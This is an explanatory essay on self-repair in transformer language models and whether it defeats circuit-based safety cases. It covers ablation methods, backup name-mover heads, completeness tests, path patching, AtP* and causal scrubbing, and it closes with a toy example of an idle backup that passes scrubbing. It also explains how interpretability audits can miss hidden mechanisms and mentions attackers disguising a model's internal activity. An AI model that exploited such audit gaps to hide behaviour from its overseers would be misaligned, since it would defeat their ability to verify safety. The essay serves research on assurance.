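# Is self-repair in neural networks a barrier to circuit-based safety assurance?

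## What self-repair is and what a circuit-based safety claim asserts

Self-repair occurs when later parts of a neural network make up for some of the effect of disabling an earlier part. Researchers have observed it mostly in large language models, and some call it "compensation". For example, a researcher might switch off a component that seems to matter for a task and find that the model still does the task nearly as well as before. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, came across this in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found it in a much larger model and named it after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace severed ones. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it in several families of models on ordinary text.

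Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which internal parts of a model produce which behaviour. If they found the parts behind a dangerous behaviour, the developer might argue that the model is safe because engineers understand those parts or have disabled them. Self-repair matters for AI safety because it interferes with the standard check on such a finding, which is to remove the parts and see whether the behaviour disappears.

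### Components, logits and circuits

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers (a vector) for each token's position. The vector starts as an encoding of the token and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and an MLP, a set of simple units called neurons that processes one position at a time.

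Each of these parts computes something from the vector and adds the result to it instead of overwriting it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and they call anything that adds to it a component, whether that is an entire MLP layer, one attention head or one neuron. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each, so 144 heads in all.

After the last layer, the model rescales the total to a standard size and multiplies it by a fixed matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a higher logit means a more probable next token. Because the final vector is a sum of component outputs, each logit is also a sum, apart from the rescaling, so one can calculate how much each component contributed to the score for "Mary". A common measure is the logit margin, which is the score for the right answer minus the score for a chosen wrong one.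 At a margin of zero, the model gives the two answers equal probability, and a margin of 2.57 means odds of about 13 to 1 in favour of the right one.

A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that researchers think produces a given behaviour. Some researchers build circuits from features, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A feature is a direction in the space of activations (the numbers inside the model during a run) that seems to represent one concept. Researchers usually find features by training a sparse dictionary, an auxiliary model that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list.

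### Removing a component

Ablating a component means replacing the output it adds to the residual stream while the model runs, and the choice of replacement matters.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with it and suspected this was because later components may depend on the average output of earlier ones as a sort of constant, and zero is an arbitrary value. They used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts. The task they studied was picking the right name in a sentence, so they took the average over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. The replacement then still carried the information that a name belonged in that place, but not which name. Resample ablation, which Rushing and Nanda used for most of their measurements, replaces the output with the component's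 output on a different piece of text. It is a case of activation patching, the general technique of running a model on one input with some activations copied from another.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats all of these as different strengths of one intervention. It uses pairs of statements, one true and one false, that are identical except for the fact asserted. On a scale where a component's activation is +1 for the current statement and −1 for its partner, the midpoint, 0, carries no information about which of the two the model is processing. Any replacement value falls somewhere on this scale, but zero and mean ablation fall at a different point for each prompt. Two researchers who both report that they "removed" a component may therefore have removed quite different amounts of its signal, and one may even have reversed it.

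### Direct effect, total effect and the size of the repair

Neural networks are unusually easy to experiment on. As McGrath and colleagues point out, experimenters know the exact causal structure, can read every value in it, and can set any value and rerun the model. They have little idea what most of the values mean, but this access lets them separate two quantities that are hard to separate in fields such as medicine.

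A component's direct effect is what it adds to the output itself. If one ablates the component and forces everything else in the model to keep its original value, the logit changes by exactly the change in the direct effect. The total effect is the full change in the output when one ablates the component and lets everything downstream respond. Write *Y* for the logit of the right answer, *z* for the component's original output and *z′* for the replacement:

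change in direct effect = *Y*(*z′*, everything else frozen) − *Y*(*z*)

total effect = *Y*(*z′*, everything downstream recomputed) − *Y*(*z*)

One would expect the total effect to be the larger of the two. Ablation wipes out the component's own contribution, and it ought to damage any later component that relied on it as well. Rushing and Nanda found that the total effect is often the smaller, and they took the gap as their measure of self-repair:

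self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the total effect on the logit and ΔDE is the change in the ablated component's direct effect. In their example, an attention head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token. Resample ablation replaces the head's activity with its activity on an unrelated text, so its new direct effect is close to zero and ΔDE is about −0.5. The logit would fall by 0.5 if the rest of the model did not respond, but it falls by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means that later parts of the model made up for three fifths of the loss.

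If the logit had fallen by 0.7, the same formula would give −0.2. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage rather than repair, because later components do worse when they lose something they need. If the logit had risen, the repair would exceed 0.5, and the model would be doing better without the head. Rushing and Nanda observed this on some individual tokens.

The cause of self-repair is unsettled. Wang and colleagues guessed that it was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages it to work when parts are missing. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

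### The name-mover heads of GPT-2 small

The standard example of self-repair comes from indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, the correct continuation of "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" is "Mary". A simple way to find the answer is to list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one left over. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 such sentences and found that it gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average margin of 3.56.

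They traced the behaviour back from the output, identifying at each step the heads that fed into those already found. This gave a circuit of 26 attention heads that carries out roughly the procedure above. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. The S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject of the sentence) pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers attention away from "John". Three name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

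To check that they had not missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once. The margin fell by only 5%. Heads that had done little before now had large direct effects on the answer, and the team called the eight strongest of them "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of the eight behaved much like ordinary name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mainly copied "John", the wrong answer.

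In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) retested the same heads on their own prompts, using zero ablation by default. Removing the three name movers lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, or from odds of about 13 to 1 to about 10 to 1, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The name movers are now usually called primary components, which carry the behaviour in the intact model, and the backups carry more of it once the primaries are gone. Ablating both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. The surplus is an interaction effect, meaning that how much a component matters depends on which others are still working, so adding up measurements made one component at a time won't give the right total.

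The drop here is about 11%, compared with 5% in the original experiment. The two experiments used different prompts and replacement values, so the results don't contradict each other, but they do mean that the amount of self-repair in GPT-2 small can only be stated for a particular test.

The formula above would miss one kind of repair. The S-inhibition heads redirect the name movers' attention and contribute little to the output directly. If one ablated them and other heads fully took over their job, the logit and the direct effect would hardly change, so the computed self-repair would be close to zero even though the compensation was complete. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that their measure covers only direct effects.

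Because of backup heads, Wang and colleagues had to ask what makes a circuit a full account of a behaviour. Their first criterion was faithfulness, which is whether the circuit reproduces the behaviour by itself. When they mean-ablated every attention head outside the circuit, what was left kept 87% of the margin. But a cruder circuit without any backup heads scored at least as well, with a margin within 0.1 of the full model's, so a faithfulness test can't detect that the backups are missing.

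So they added completeness, which is whether the circuit also responds to further ablations as the full model does. Imagine a model with two identical circuits running in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who finds only one of them has a perfectly faithful circuit. Now ablate that circuit. The researcher's account predicts that nothing is left, while the real model carries on with the other one. In symbols, let *F*(*M*) be the average margin of the full model and *F*(*C*) that of the circuit. A complete circuit keeps

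|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

small for every set *K* of components in the circuit. The word "every" makes this a severe test. Even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, and Wang and colleagues could only sample. Their circuit did well when they removed random sets of heads, or whole classes such as the name movers. But when they searched deliberately for the sets that would embarrass it most, they found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original margin. One of the most carefully studied circuits in any language model is therefore faithful and, by its discoverers' own test, incomplete.

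### Three claims that a circuit might support

Developers who want to show that a system is safe can write a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a report that makes a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) takes its definition from the older literature on safety-critical systems, which also requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Validity matters here because the same circuit can serve as evidence for three different claims, and evidence that is good enough for one may be worthless for another.

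The weakest is a presence claim, that a particular mechanism produces the behaviour in the intact model. One example is the claim that the three name movers write "Mary" to the output, which the discovery of the backups did not refute. Self-repair does make ablation poor evidence about such claims, since a small drop in performance may mean that a component is unimportant or that it is important and well backed up. In the extreme case of a component with a large direct effect and perfect repair, Rushing and Nanda think it is unclear what its "true effect" is.

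A removal claim is the stronger claim that disabling a particular mechanism removes the behaviour. Self-repair can make this claim false. For example, GPT-2 small can still pick the right name without its three name movers. The error is easy to expose by disabling the mechanism, letting the rest of the model respond, and checking whether the behaviour remains, but the result holds only for the inputs tested.

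The strongest claim is an absence claim, that the model has no other mechanism for the behaviour. Self-repair poses the biggest problem for this claim, because a backup may contribute so little while the primary components are working that a study of the intact model gives no reason to suspect it. The claim also rules out any separate mechanism that is active only on some unusual input, even without ablation.

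If a mechanism is the only one producing a behaviour, disabling it will end the behaviour, but a successful removal test doesn't establish that the mechanism was the only one. This asymmetry is a problem for safety because developers usually most want to make the removal claim or the absence claim about a dangerous behaviour, and a circuit diagram on its own is evidence only of presence.

One broad position is that self-repair defeats circuit-based assurance in principle, because ablation changes the system being tested and nobody can show that a list of backup components is complete. The other is that self-repair can be measured and that a well-designed test can allow for it.

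## The case that self-repair is a fundamental barrier

An engineer can certify a bolt by testing it alone, because its strength doesn't depend on which other bolts are in place. Ablation ought to offer the same kind of test for the parts of a neural network. On the pessimistic view, self-repair means that it can't:

1. To certify a model by auditing its parts, an auditor has to establish by test what role each part plays in the behaviour of concern.
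2. In a model that repairs itself, the result of testing one part depends on which other parts are working at the time.
3. The auditor would therefore have to test each part alongside every combination of the others, and there are far too many combinations.
4. So no finite set of part-level tests that anyone could run certifies the whole model.

The words "that anyone could run" make this an argument about feasibility, because a model has finitely many components and therefore finitely many combinations of them. A stricter version could add that replacement values vary continuously, so even a single component has infinitely many possible ablations.

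Step 3 also assumes that the interactions between parts follow no pattern. If an auditor could use a few tests to find a rule that predicted the rest, they could skip most of the combinations, so much of the dispute is about how regular self-repair is. Step 1 matters most for absence claims. A developer who makes only a removal claim can disable the suspect parts and test the whole model without knowing what each part does.

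### The evidence that a part's role depends on the others

The original experiment used Chinchilla 7B, a language model from Google DeepMind. McGrath and colleagues gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they measured each layer's direct effect on the most probable next token and the total effect on that token of replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts, and the two were poorly correlated except in the late layers.

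The gap arose because later layers compensated, restoring about 70% of the lost logit at middle depths. The response was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where compensation explained 92% of the variance in the changes that followed an ablation. That figure measures how predictable the response was from prompt to prompt, not how much of the loss the model recovered. The model was trained without dropout, so it had not been trained to cope with missing parts.

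In the cases that McGrath and colleagues examined closely, only one later attention layer greatly increased its contribution after an ablation, while the others hardly changed. Backups this concentrated should be easier to find, which counts against the pessimistic view. But the team also concluded that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation, which is close to the worst case for an auditor who uses ablation to find important components. They were unsure whether to credit an answer to the layer that produces it in the intact model or to the layers that would have taken over if that layer were ablated.

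Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace the difficulty to an assumption in the usual tests of whether an explanation is faithful, namely that removing component A has the same effect whether or not component B is present. When that assumption fails, a component's importance "is not an inherent property but emerges from interactions", which is step 2 of the argument.

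Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later-layer attention heads, across several model families and sizes, when they removed single heads on ordinary text. McGrath and colleagues had made a more drastic intervention, removing entire layers, and had used only factual prompts. For many of their measurements, Rushing and Nanda used a million tokens from The Pile, the dataset on which the Pythia models were trained. To ensure they measured repair of a head's actual function, they averaged over the 2% of tokens on which that head had its largest direct effect.

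Rushing and Nanda had hoped that smaller ablations would give cleaner results, but the amount of repair varied greatly from token to token. For some heads in Pythia-410M with a large direct effect, the size of that effect on a given token barely predicted what ablation would do there. On some tokens, the repair exceeded the loss. They rejected any rule of the form "late heads are repaired by 70%" and doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. If they are right, step 3 looks strong, because an auditor has no rule for extrapolating from tested combinations to untested ones.

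Some of this repair may be an artefact of the ablation test. Rushing and Nanda traced part of it to the rescaling step before the output, which responds to any change in the size of the running total. They also warned that ablation can put a model into an internal state that no input would produce. This is somewhat reassuring for a developer who makes claims only about the intact model, but not for one who proposes to make a model safe by ablating something, because users would then get the altered model.

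### Self-repair in newer and larger models

Both founding studies used models that are now old, and later work has complicated their findings. Ahmad and colleagues present the main challenge to the idea that repair follows no regular pattern. When they removed some of the upstream signal in four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, 68 of 81 downstream directions responded roughly in proportion to the amount removed. They tested one kind of true-or-false judgement, so the regularity may not extend to everything a model does, but a rule of this sort would undermine step 3.

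The amount of self-repair may also depend on model size. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) compares six Pythia models on the task with Mary and John. The models have between 410 million and 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same data in the same order. Because the same number of heads can contribute different amounts to the margin in different models, the paper compares them at equal damage, defined as a loss of 0.5 logits in the ablated heads' direct contribution to the margin.

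In the smallest model, the rest of the network restored about 0.55 logits, leaving the margin slightly higher than before the damage. In the largest, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits stayed lost. Gupta and colleagues saw the same trend in a second family of models, OPT, and when they reduced the numerical precision of the heads' weights, as developers do to make models cheaper to run. In that test, the share of the damage that reached the output rose overall from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest.

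This counts against the view that self-repair gets worse as models grow. If the trend continued, ablating a component in a frontier model would show fairly accurately what the component does. But the evidence comes from one templated task in models of at most 12 billion parameters, which is too little to extrapolate to the systems that most need certifying.

### Whether a circuit belongs to one behaviour

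Step 1 requires that parts have roles to discover. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* by checking whether circuits are consistent and specific. A circuit is consistent if it uses mostly the same parts on every example of a task, and specific if it matters more to that task than the circuits of other tasks do.

They used five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the Mary-and-John task, a multiple-choice question about colours, and two sets of school science questions. For each task, they took 1,000 examples and applied two automated methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which estimate how much each part matters without ablating every part separately. They kept the top 10% of parts on each example and defined the task's circuit as the parts kept in at least half of the examples.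 They then set the circuit's outputs to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

They ran the whole procedure twice, once with attention heads and MLP layers as the circuit components and once with individual neurons. In the table, reuse is the typical share of one example's circuit that is also in the task's circuit. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed, minus the average loss when another task's circuit is removed.

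| | Heads and MLP layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLP layers are consistent across examples but hardly specific to their task. On average, destroying another task's circuit hurts performance on a task about as much as destroying the task's own circuit. In one Llama model, all six circuits shared 17 components. Fourteen of these were MLP layers, which probably do general work that every task needs. Neuron circuits are specific, but few of their neurons recur from one example to the next. Li and Subramani tried feature circuits in only one model, where they were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

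The two methods also produced different circuits. On a scale from 0 (no shared parts) to 1 (identical circuits), the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task scored 0.23 at the level of heads and MLP layers. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks scored 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

An auditor who ablates a circuit and sees a dangerous ability collapse therefore has only weak evidence of having found the mechanism for that ability. Ablating an unrelated circuit, such as the one for addition, might cause the same collapse. The auditor could check for this by also ablating a few unrelated circuits and seeing whether the ability survives.

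Li and Subramani did not measure self-repair, though, and most of their ablations did serious damage, which shows that repair has limits. Only one result looks like repair. Ablating the neuron circuit for the Mary-and-John task left accuracy on that task unchanged. Backup components could explain this, but the method could also have picked the wrong neurons. The circuits also do not share all their components. Ablating those that belonged only to the addition circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

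*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that disagreement between circuits may be less worrying than it looks, because different circuits can share a mechanism. The team extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five Pythia models, varying how common the words in the prompts were and repeating each extraction three times. The circuits looked different, but a core that most of them shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. The search algorithm removes connections one by one and keeps those that seem to matter. If two routes can do the same job, it can discard either, and a small difference in the prompts may determine which one it removes.

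So finding mismatched circuits doesn't prove that a model has no stable mechanism. But the search gets its tidy result by discarding routes that the model can do without, and those routes may later serve as backups. Leaving them out is harmless in an explanation of how the model copies words, but it is the error an auditor is trying to avoid when claiming that something is absent from the model.

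### Degeneracy and the argument from complex systems

Biologists have faced the same problem for much longer. They call a system degenerate when structurally different parts can perform the same function, as when several three-letter sequences of DNA code for the same amino acid. Degeneracy often hides the effects of removing a gene. *Genetic compensation*, a 2017 review, traces the idea to 1932, when geneticists reported that male fruit flies double the output of their single X chromosome to match females, who have two. It also cites the finding that only 20% of yeast's protein-coding genes are essential for growth in the laboratory, and reports of mouse, zebrafish and plant mutants that show no visible effect of a missing gene.

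The method of removal also matters in genetics. Geneticists can knock a gene out permanently or knock it down, which temporarily disrupts its protein in an otherwise normal animal. According to *The neuronal migration hypothesis of dyslexia*, a review that had to reconcile conflicting results from the two methods, knockouts are more likely to trigger compensation. One estimate put the mismatch between the methods in zebrafish at around 80%, and compensation may account for some of it. Similarly, zero, mean and resample ablation can give different results on the same attention head.

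*Degeneracy in hippocampal physiology and plasticity*, a review about a brain region involved in memory, offers the most useful warning for an auditor. Normal behaviour after a gene knockout doesn't show that the gene was unimportant, and impaired behaviour doesn't show that the system lacks alternatives, because a degenerate system need not compensate for every loss. The same caution applies to a successful removal test on a language model.

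The comparison with biology is weak in one respect, because a mutant embryo has time to adjust as it grows up without the gene, while a language model under ablation has fixed weights. The model's whole response takes place in one run, which an experimenter can repeat exactly and inspect in full. Compensation in animals is a good reason to distrust single knockouts, but it doesn't show that self-repair is as hard to study in a model.

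In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a commentary for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) draw a much broader conclusion from the comparison with complex systems. They think explaining a large model through its neurons and circuits is as misguided as forecasting the weather by following molecules. They point out that models often keep most of their behaviour after losing entire layers, and infer that we can learn much less from individual components than from the organisation between them. They would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering that Hendrycks helped develop.

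Most of their case is unrelated to self-repair. They argue that nobody can compress terabytes of weights into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp, that any such compression loses the unusual cases where much of the danger lies, and that years of expensive research have produced very little. The point about unusual cases is the most relevant to assurance, but it also applies to their own approach. A pattern that describes a model's general behaviour may miss the rare input on which the model behaves differently, and an auditor who knows that a model keeps most of its behaviour without a layer learns nothing from this about the rest.

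One can also accept degeneracy and keep looking for mechanisms. Training fixes a model's behaviour without fixing its internal workings, which *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) treats as a key obstacle to interpretability. The paper proposes looking for what all the different ways of producing the same behaviour have in common. If such common structure exists, it could supply the roles that step 1 needs. But an auditor who had a description of it would still not know how many ways a particular model has of producing the behaviour.

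### Who holds the strong view

Most of the researchers whose results support the four-step argument do not accept its conclusion. McGrath and colleagues called the Hydra effect a challenge to automating ablation studies but added that incomplete repair leaves some signal to work with. Rushing and Nanda said self-repair makes ablation unreliable but thought the search for circuits could largely survive it. Li and Subramani still consider circuits useful if researchers are more careful about what they claim. Kadem and Zheng favour intervening on attention heads and cite its success in suppressing toxic outputs.

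Two broader surveys also stop short of the strong view. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that it is hard to tell whether a mechanism is sufficient for a behaviour or is one of several that jointly produce it, and describes a clear gap between explaining a model and guaranteeing its safety. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) acknowledges that networks do not divide naturally into neurons, heads and layers, and treats finding better units as a problem for the field to solve.

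Matt Farr and colleagues come closest to calling self-repair a barrier in principle. Their *Management of Substrate-Specific AI Capabilities*, on the research site Groundless, links some pessimistic theories of AI risk to experiments in which attackers disguised a model's internal activity. They see the Hydra effect as a related case of multiple realizability, the term in philosophy of mind for when many different structures can carry out the same function. They think this points to limits in the whole project of explaining a model through its causal parts, not just to a need for better tools. But they propose to supplement that project rather than abandon it, and they don't prove that an audit must fail.

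Hendrycks and Hiscott are more dismissive of mechanistic interpretability, but they don't mention self-repair by name. The four-step argument therefore goes further than anything these researchers assert.

### The reply from partial repair

The most immediate reply, from Rushing and Nanda, is that finding a circuit only requires knowing which components are important, and importance is extremely heavy-tailed. A few components matter a great deal and most hardly matter. Suppose one head contributes 2 logits to the right answer and a thousand others contribute 0.01 each. If a researcher ablates the first head and later components restore 70% of the loss, the logit still falls by 0.6. That is 60 times the effect of ablating one of the others, even if nothing repairs the small losses.

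This works as long as the repair is partial. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that on narrow sets of prompts a model may make up the whole loss or more, and that uneven repair could lead researchers to misclassify borderline components. In the smallest model that Gupta and colleagues tested, for example, ablating heads that contributed half a logit slightly increased the margin. Anyone who ranked those heads by total effect would have concluded that they did nothing useful. This is a realistic worry because an audit of one dangerous behaviour may well use a narrow set of prompts. Measuring direct effects as well would catch many such cases, but it would miss components that act only through other components.

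Partly repairing a logit can also fully restore a behaviour, because what a user sees depends on which token has the highest logit. If the margin between the top two answers falls from 3 logits to 1, the model still prefers the same answer, at odds of nearly 3 to 1. An auditor assessing a safety claim has to determine whether the model still does the dangerous thing, and a large drop in the margin isn't enough to show that it doesn't.

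Even where the reply succeeds, it helps much less with an absence claim. A researcher looking for a circuit can miss a few minor members without much harm, but an absence claim covers every component that isn't on the list and fails if any of them can take over. The heavy tail makes the auditor's job harder because it contains nearly all the components, including idle backups. When Gong and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of ablating each one alone, a known backup outranked a randomly chosen other head only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

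Backups may be harder to list in larger models, even if those models repair less. Gupta and colleagues counted how many heads accounted for 90% of the positive response to the damage. The number was one in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and 34 in the 12-billion-parameter model. The net response of the larger model's attention heads was only 0.07 logits. Yet when the team held the selected heads at their original outputs, so that they could not respond, the damage grew by about 0.30 logits. Other heads may have been pushing the answer the opposite way and cancelling most of the help, though Gupta and colleagues have not tested this. An auditor who saw only the net response might reasonably have concluded that the model had no backups worth listing.

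## The case that self-repair can be managed with causal scrubbing and total-effect patching

Gupta and colleagues found the hidden backups in the largest Pythia model by holding selected heads at their original outputs. Researchers who think self-repair is manageable rely on being able to set any value in a network and rerun it in this way. They treat compensation as one more causal effect, so if disabling one head makes another contribute more, a good account of the model should include the link between them, and researchers can test whether it does.

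*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) supplies a theory for this position. It calls the low-level details of an AI model "known, but opaque" and describes mechanistic interpretability as the search for understandable algorithms that faithfully simplify those details. Self-repair is one of the known details, so it does not rule out such an algorithm. The practical difficulty is telling a good simplification from one that leaves out the backup mechanisms.

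### What a total effect counts and what it hides

The simplest way to account for self-repair is to measure total effects, which already include any compensation by backup components. Total effects are therefore the right measure for claims about what happens when a component is removed.

But a total effect is a single number, so it doesn't show how the repair was divided among later components. In the earlier example, those components restored 0.3 of the 0.5 logits that a head had contributed. One head may have supplied all 0.3, thirty neurons may have supplied 0.01 each, or one head may have added 0.8 while another removed 0.5. The total effect is the same in each case, but an auditor who also wanted to disable the backups would need to know which case applied.

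Researchers split the total effect by freezing everything downstream at its original values, which leaves only the direct effect, and then unfreezing one component. Any further change in the logit comes from that component's response. Rushing and Nanda did this with the rescaling step before the output. They ablated a head and froze everything after it except the scaling factor, and a noticeable part of the lost logit came back. They estimate that rescaling, which would not appear in a list of backup heads and neurons, may account for about 30% of the self-repair of direct effects.

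The shares that researchers find this way need not add up to the total. If one backup uses another's output, unfreezing both together can have a different effect from the sum of unfreezing each separately, so the split depends on the order in which researchers unfreeze them.

### Path patching

Freezing also lets researchers measure the influence of one component on another. Wang and colleagues introduced a procedure for this called path patching:

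1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a different prompt, and store the activations from both.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sending head set to its value from the other prompt and every other attention head frozen. Record what the receiving component would now compute.
3. Run the original prompt a last time with the receiving component set to the recorded value, and measure the change in the logit margin.

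The second step blocks every route from sender to receiver that passes through another attention head, so a backup head can't compensate and distort the measurement. But the MLPs still recompute, so the procedure doesn't isolate the direct connection.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, turned this into a test of whole hypotheses. The researcher lists the paths through the network that supposedly matter for a behaviour. The test then feeds the original input along those paths and a different input along all the others. If the list is right, the output should barely change. The score is

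proportion explained = (1 − average change in output ÷ average change when no path is on the list) × 100%

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried the method on induction, the ability to continue a sequence that has occurred before. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", for example, a model with this ability will predict "athan". The standard explanation involves two heads. One marks each token with the token that came before it, and the other uses those marks to find what followed "N" last time. In a small two-layer model, this account explained only 28.2% of what the two induction heads did. The researchers looked at where it failed and added paths, which raised the figure to 73.5%. They also found that one of the heads favours words that simply tend to recur.

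The test averages over inputs, so a hypothesis can score well and still fail badly on a few of them. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest using the largest unexplained change instead when rare failures matter. Rare failures usually matter in a safety case, but nobody can run every input to find the largest change.

### AtP* and effects that cancel

Measuring every total effect in a large model takes a lot of compute because each one needs a separate run. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, studied attribution patching, which estimates all of these effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass. The backward pass gives the slope of the output with respect to each activation. Multiplying that slope by the change a patch would make to the activation estimates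 the patch's effect.

Self-repair can make this shortcut misleading, because a small error in the estimated response can cause a proportionally much larger error in the total effect. Suppose a neuron adds 1.00 to the output directly and triggers a downstream response of −0.90, so its total effect is 0.10. If the shortcut overestimates the response by 10%, its estimates are −0.99 for the response and 0.01 for the total, which makes the neuron look a tenth as important as it is.

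The improved method, AtP*, adds a correction called GradDrop and a fix for an unrelated problem with attention. GradDrop repeats the estimate once for each layer, blocking any influence through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the results. When it blocks the layer that contains the response, the estimate returns to the neuron's full 1.00, which raises the average.

Kramár and colleagues checked whether cancellation explained the misses. In Pythia-12B, on a prompt about which country Barcelona is in, they examined the three worst misses that GradDrop had corrected. Two were neurons with direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, so responses elsewhere in the model had cancelled most of their direct effects. The third neuron had no direct effect, so its miss needs a different explanation. Cancellation tended to depend on the prompt, and GradDrop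 helped less when they averaged over many prompts.

AtP* estimates total effects more accurately, but Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that even an exact total effect understates the importance of a component when others compensate for its loss. They point out that anyone worried about this can also calculate every component's direct effect with little compute.

They also offer an upper bound on what the method has missed, which looks useful for a safety case. After setting aside the top-ranked components, they patch random subsets of the rest and compare the average result with and without each component. They can then say, with 99% confidence for example, that no component outside the list has an effect above a certain size. But the calculation assumes that effects are roughly additive, and the procedure never patches the top-ranked components. An idle backup would have almost no effect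 under these conditions, so it could satisfy the bound and still take over if the primary components were removed.

### How causal scrubbing works

Path patching tests which parts of a network matter. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes a method that also tests claims about what those parts compute.

A causal scrubbing hypothesis has three parts: a graph of the network's computation, a simpler graph that serves as the interpretation, and a mapping from each step of the interpretation to a part of the network. In Redwood's example, the input is three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, component B checks the same for the second, and component D gives "yes" if either check succeeds. Under this hypothesis, the third number and another component, C, don't matter.

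If this is right, many changes to the network's activations should be harmless. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both start with a number above 3, so one could replace A's activation on the first input with its activation on the second. The algorithm makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows:

1. Choose a reference input at random and start from the network's output.
2. For each important component that feeds into the current one, choose a random input on which the interpretation gives the same value as on the reference input.
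3. For the unimportant components that feed into it, choose any random input and use their activations on that.
4. Work backwards in the same way through everything that feeds into the important components, until reaching the input.
5. Calculate the output from this patchwork of activations and compare it with the right answer for the reference input.

Averaging over many reference inputs gives the performance of the "scrubbed" network. The score is the percentage of the original performance that this network keeps, where 100% is the performance of the intact network and 0% is the performance when the correct answers are shuffled.

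When Redwood Research call a component unimportant, they mean that its activations carry no information relevant to the task, not that the network would keep working without the component. They therefore test the claim by replacing activations with real ones from other inputs. They argue that zero and mean ablation test a slightly different network from the one under study. This is a good reason to use real activations when the claim concerns the intact network, but the approach causes problems when there are backup components.

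### One backup that scrubbing finds and one that it misses

A simpler example is a network that checks whether a single number is greater than 3. Half of the test numbers are. Components A and B are duplicates that each output 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and the network answers "yes" if either outputs 1. If a researcher sets A's output to zero, the network still gets every answer right because B still works, and the same is true the other way round. Testing one component at a time would suggest that neither matters.

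Now suppose a researcher hypothesizes that only A matters. Scrubbing replaces A's activation with one from another number on the same side of 3, so A is always right, and replaces B's activation with one from a random number. When the true answer is "yes", A outputs 1 and the network is right. When the true answer is "no", B outputs 1 half of the time and makes the network wrong. Accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. Shuffling the answers would give 50% accuracy, and 75% is halfway between that and 100%, so the hypothesis scores only 50%. Adding B to the hypothesis raises the score to 100%, so scrubbing has revealed a backup that single ablations missed.

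Now suppose B is idle while A is working. A outputs +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". B outputs 0 if it receives either of these from A, but if it receives 0, it does the check itself. The network answers "yes" if the two outputs add up to more than zero. The same hypothesis, which leaves out B, now passes perfectly. A works on every test number, so B's activation is 0 each time, and swapping one 0 for another changes nothing.

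The table gives the network's accuracy in each case.

| Test | B duplicates A | B is idle until A outputs 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Set A to zero | 100% | 100% |
| Resample A from a random number | 75% | 50% |
| Scrub, with only A in the hypothesis | 75% | 100% |

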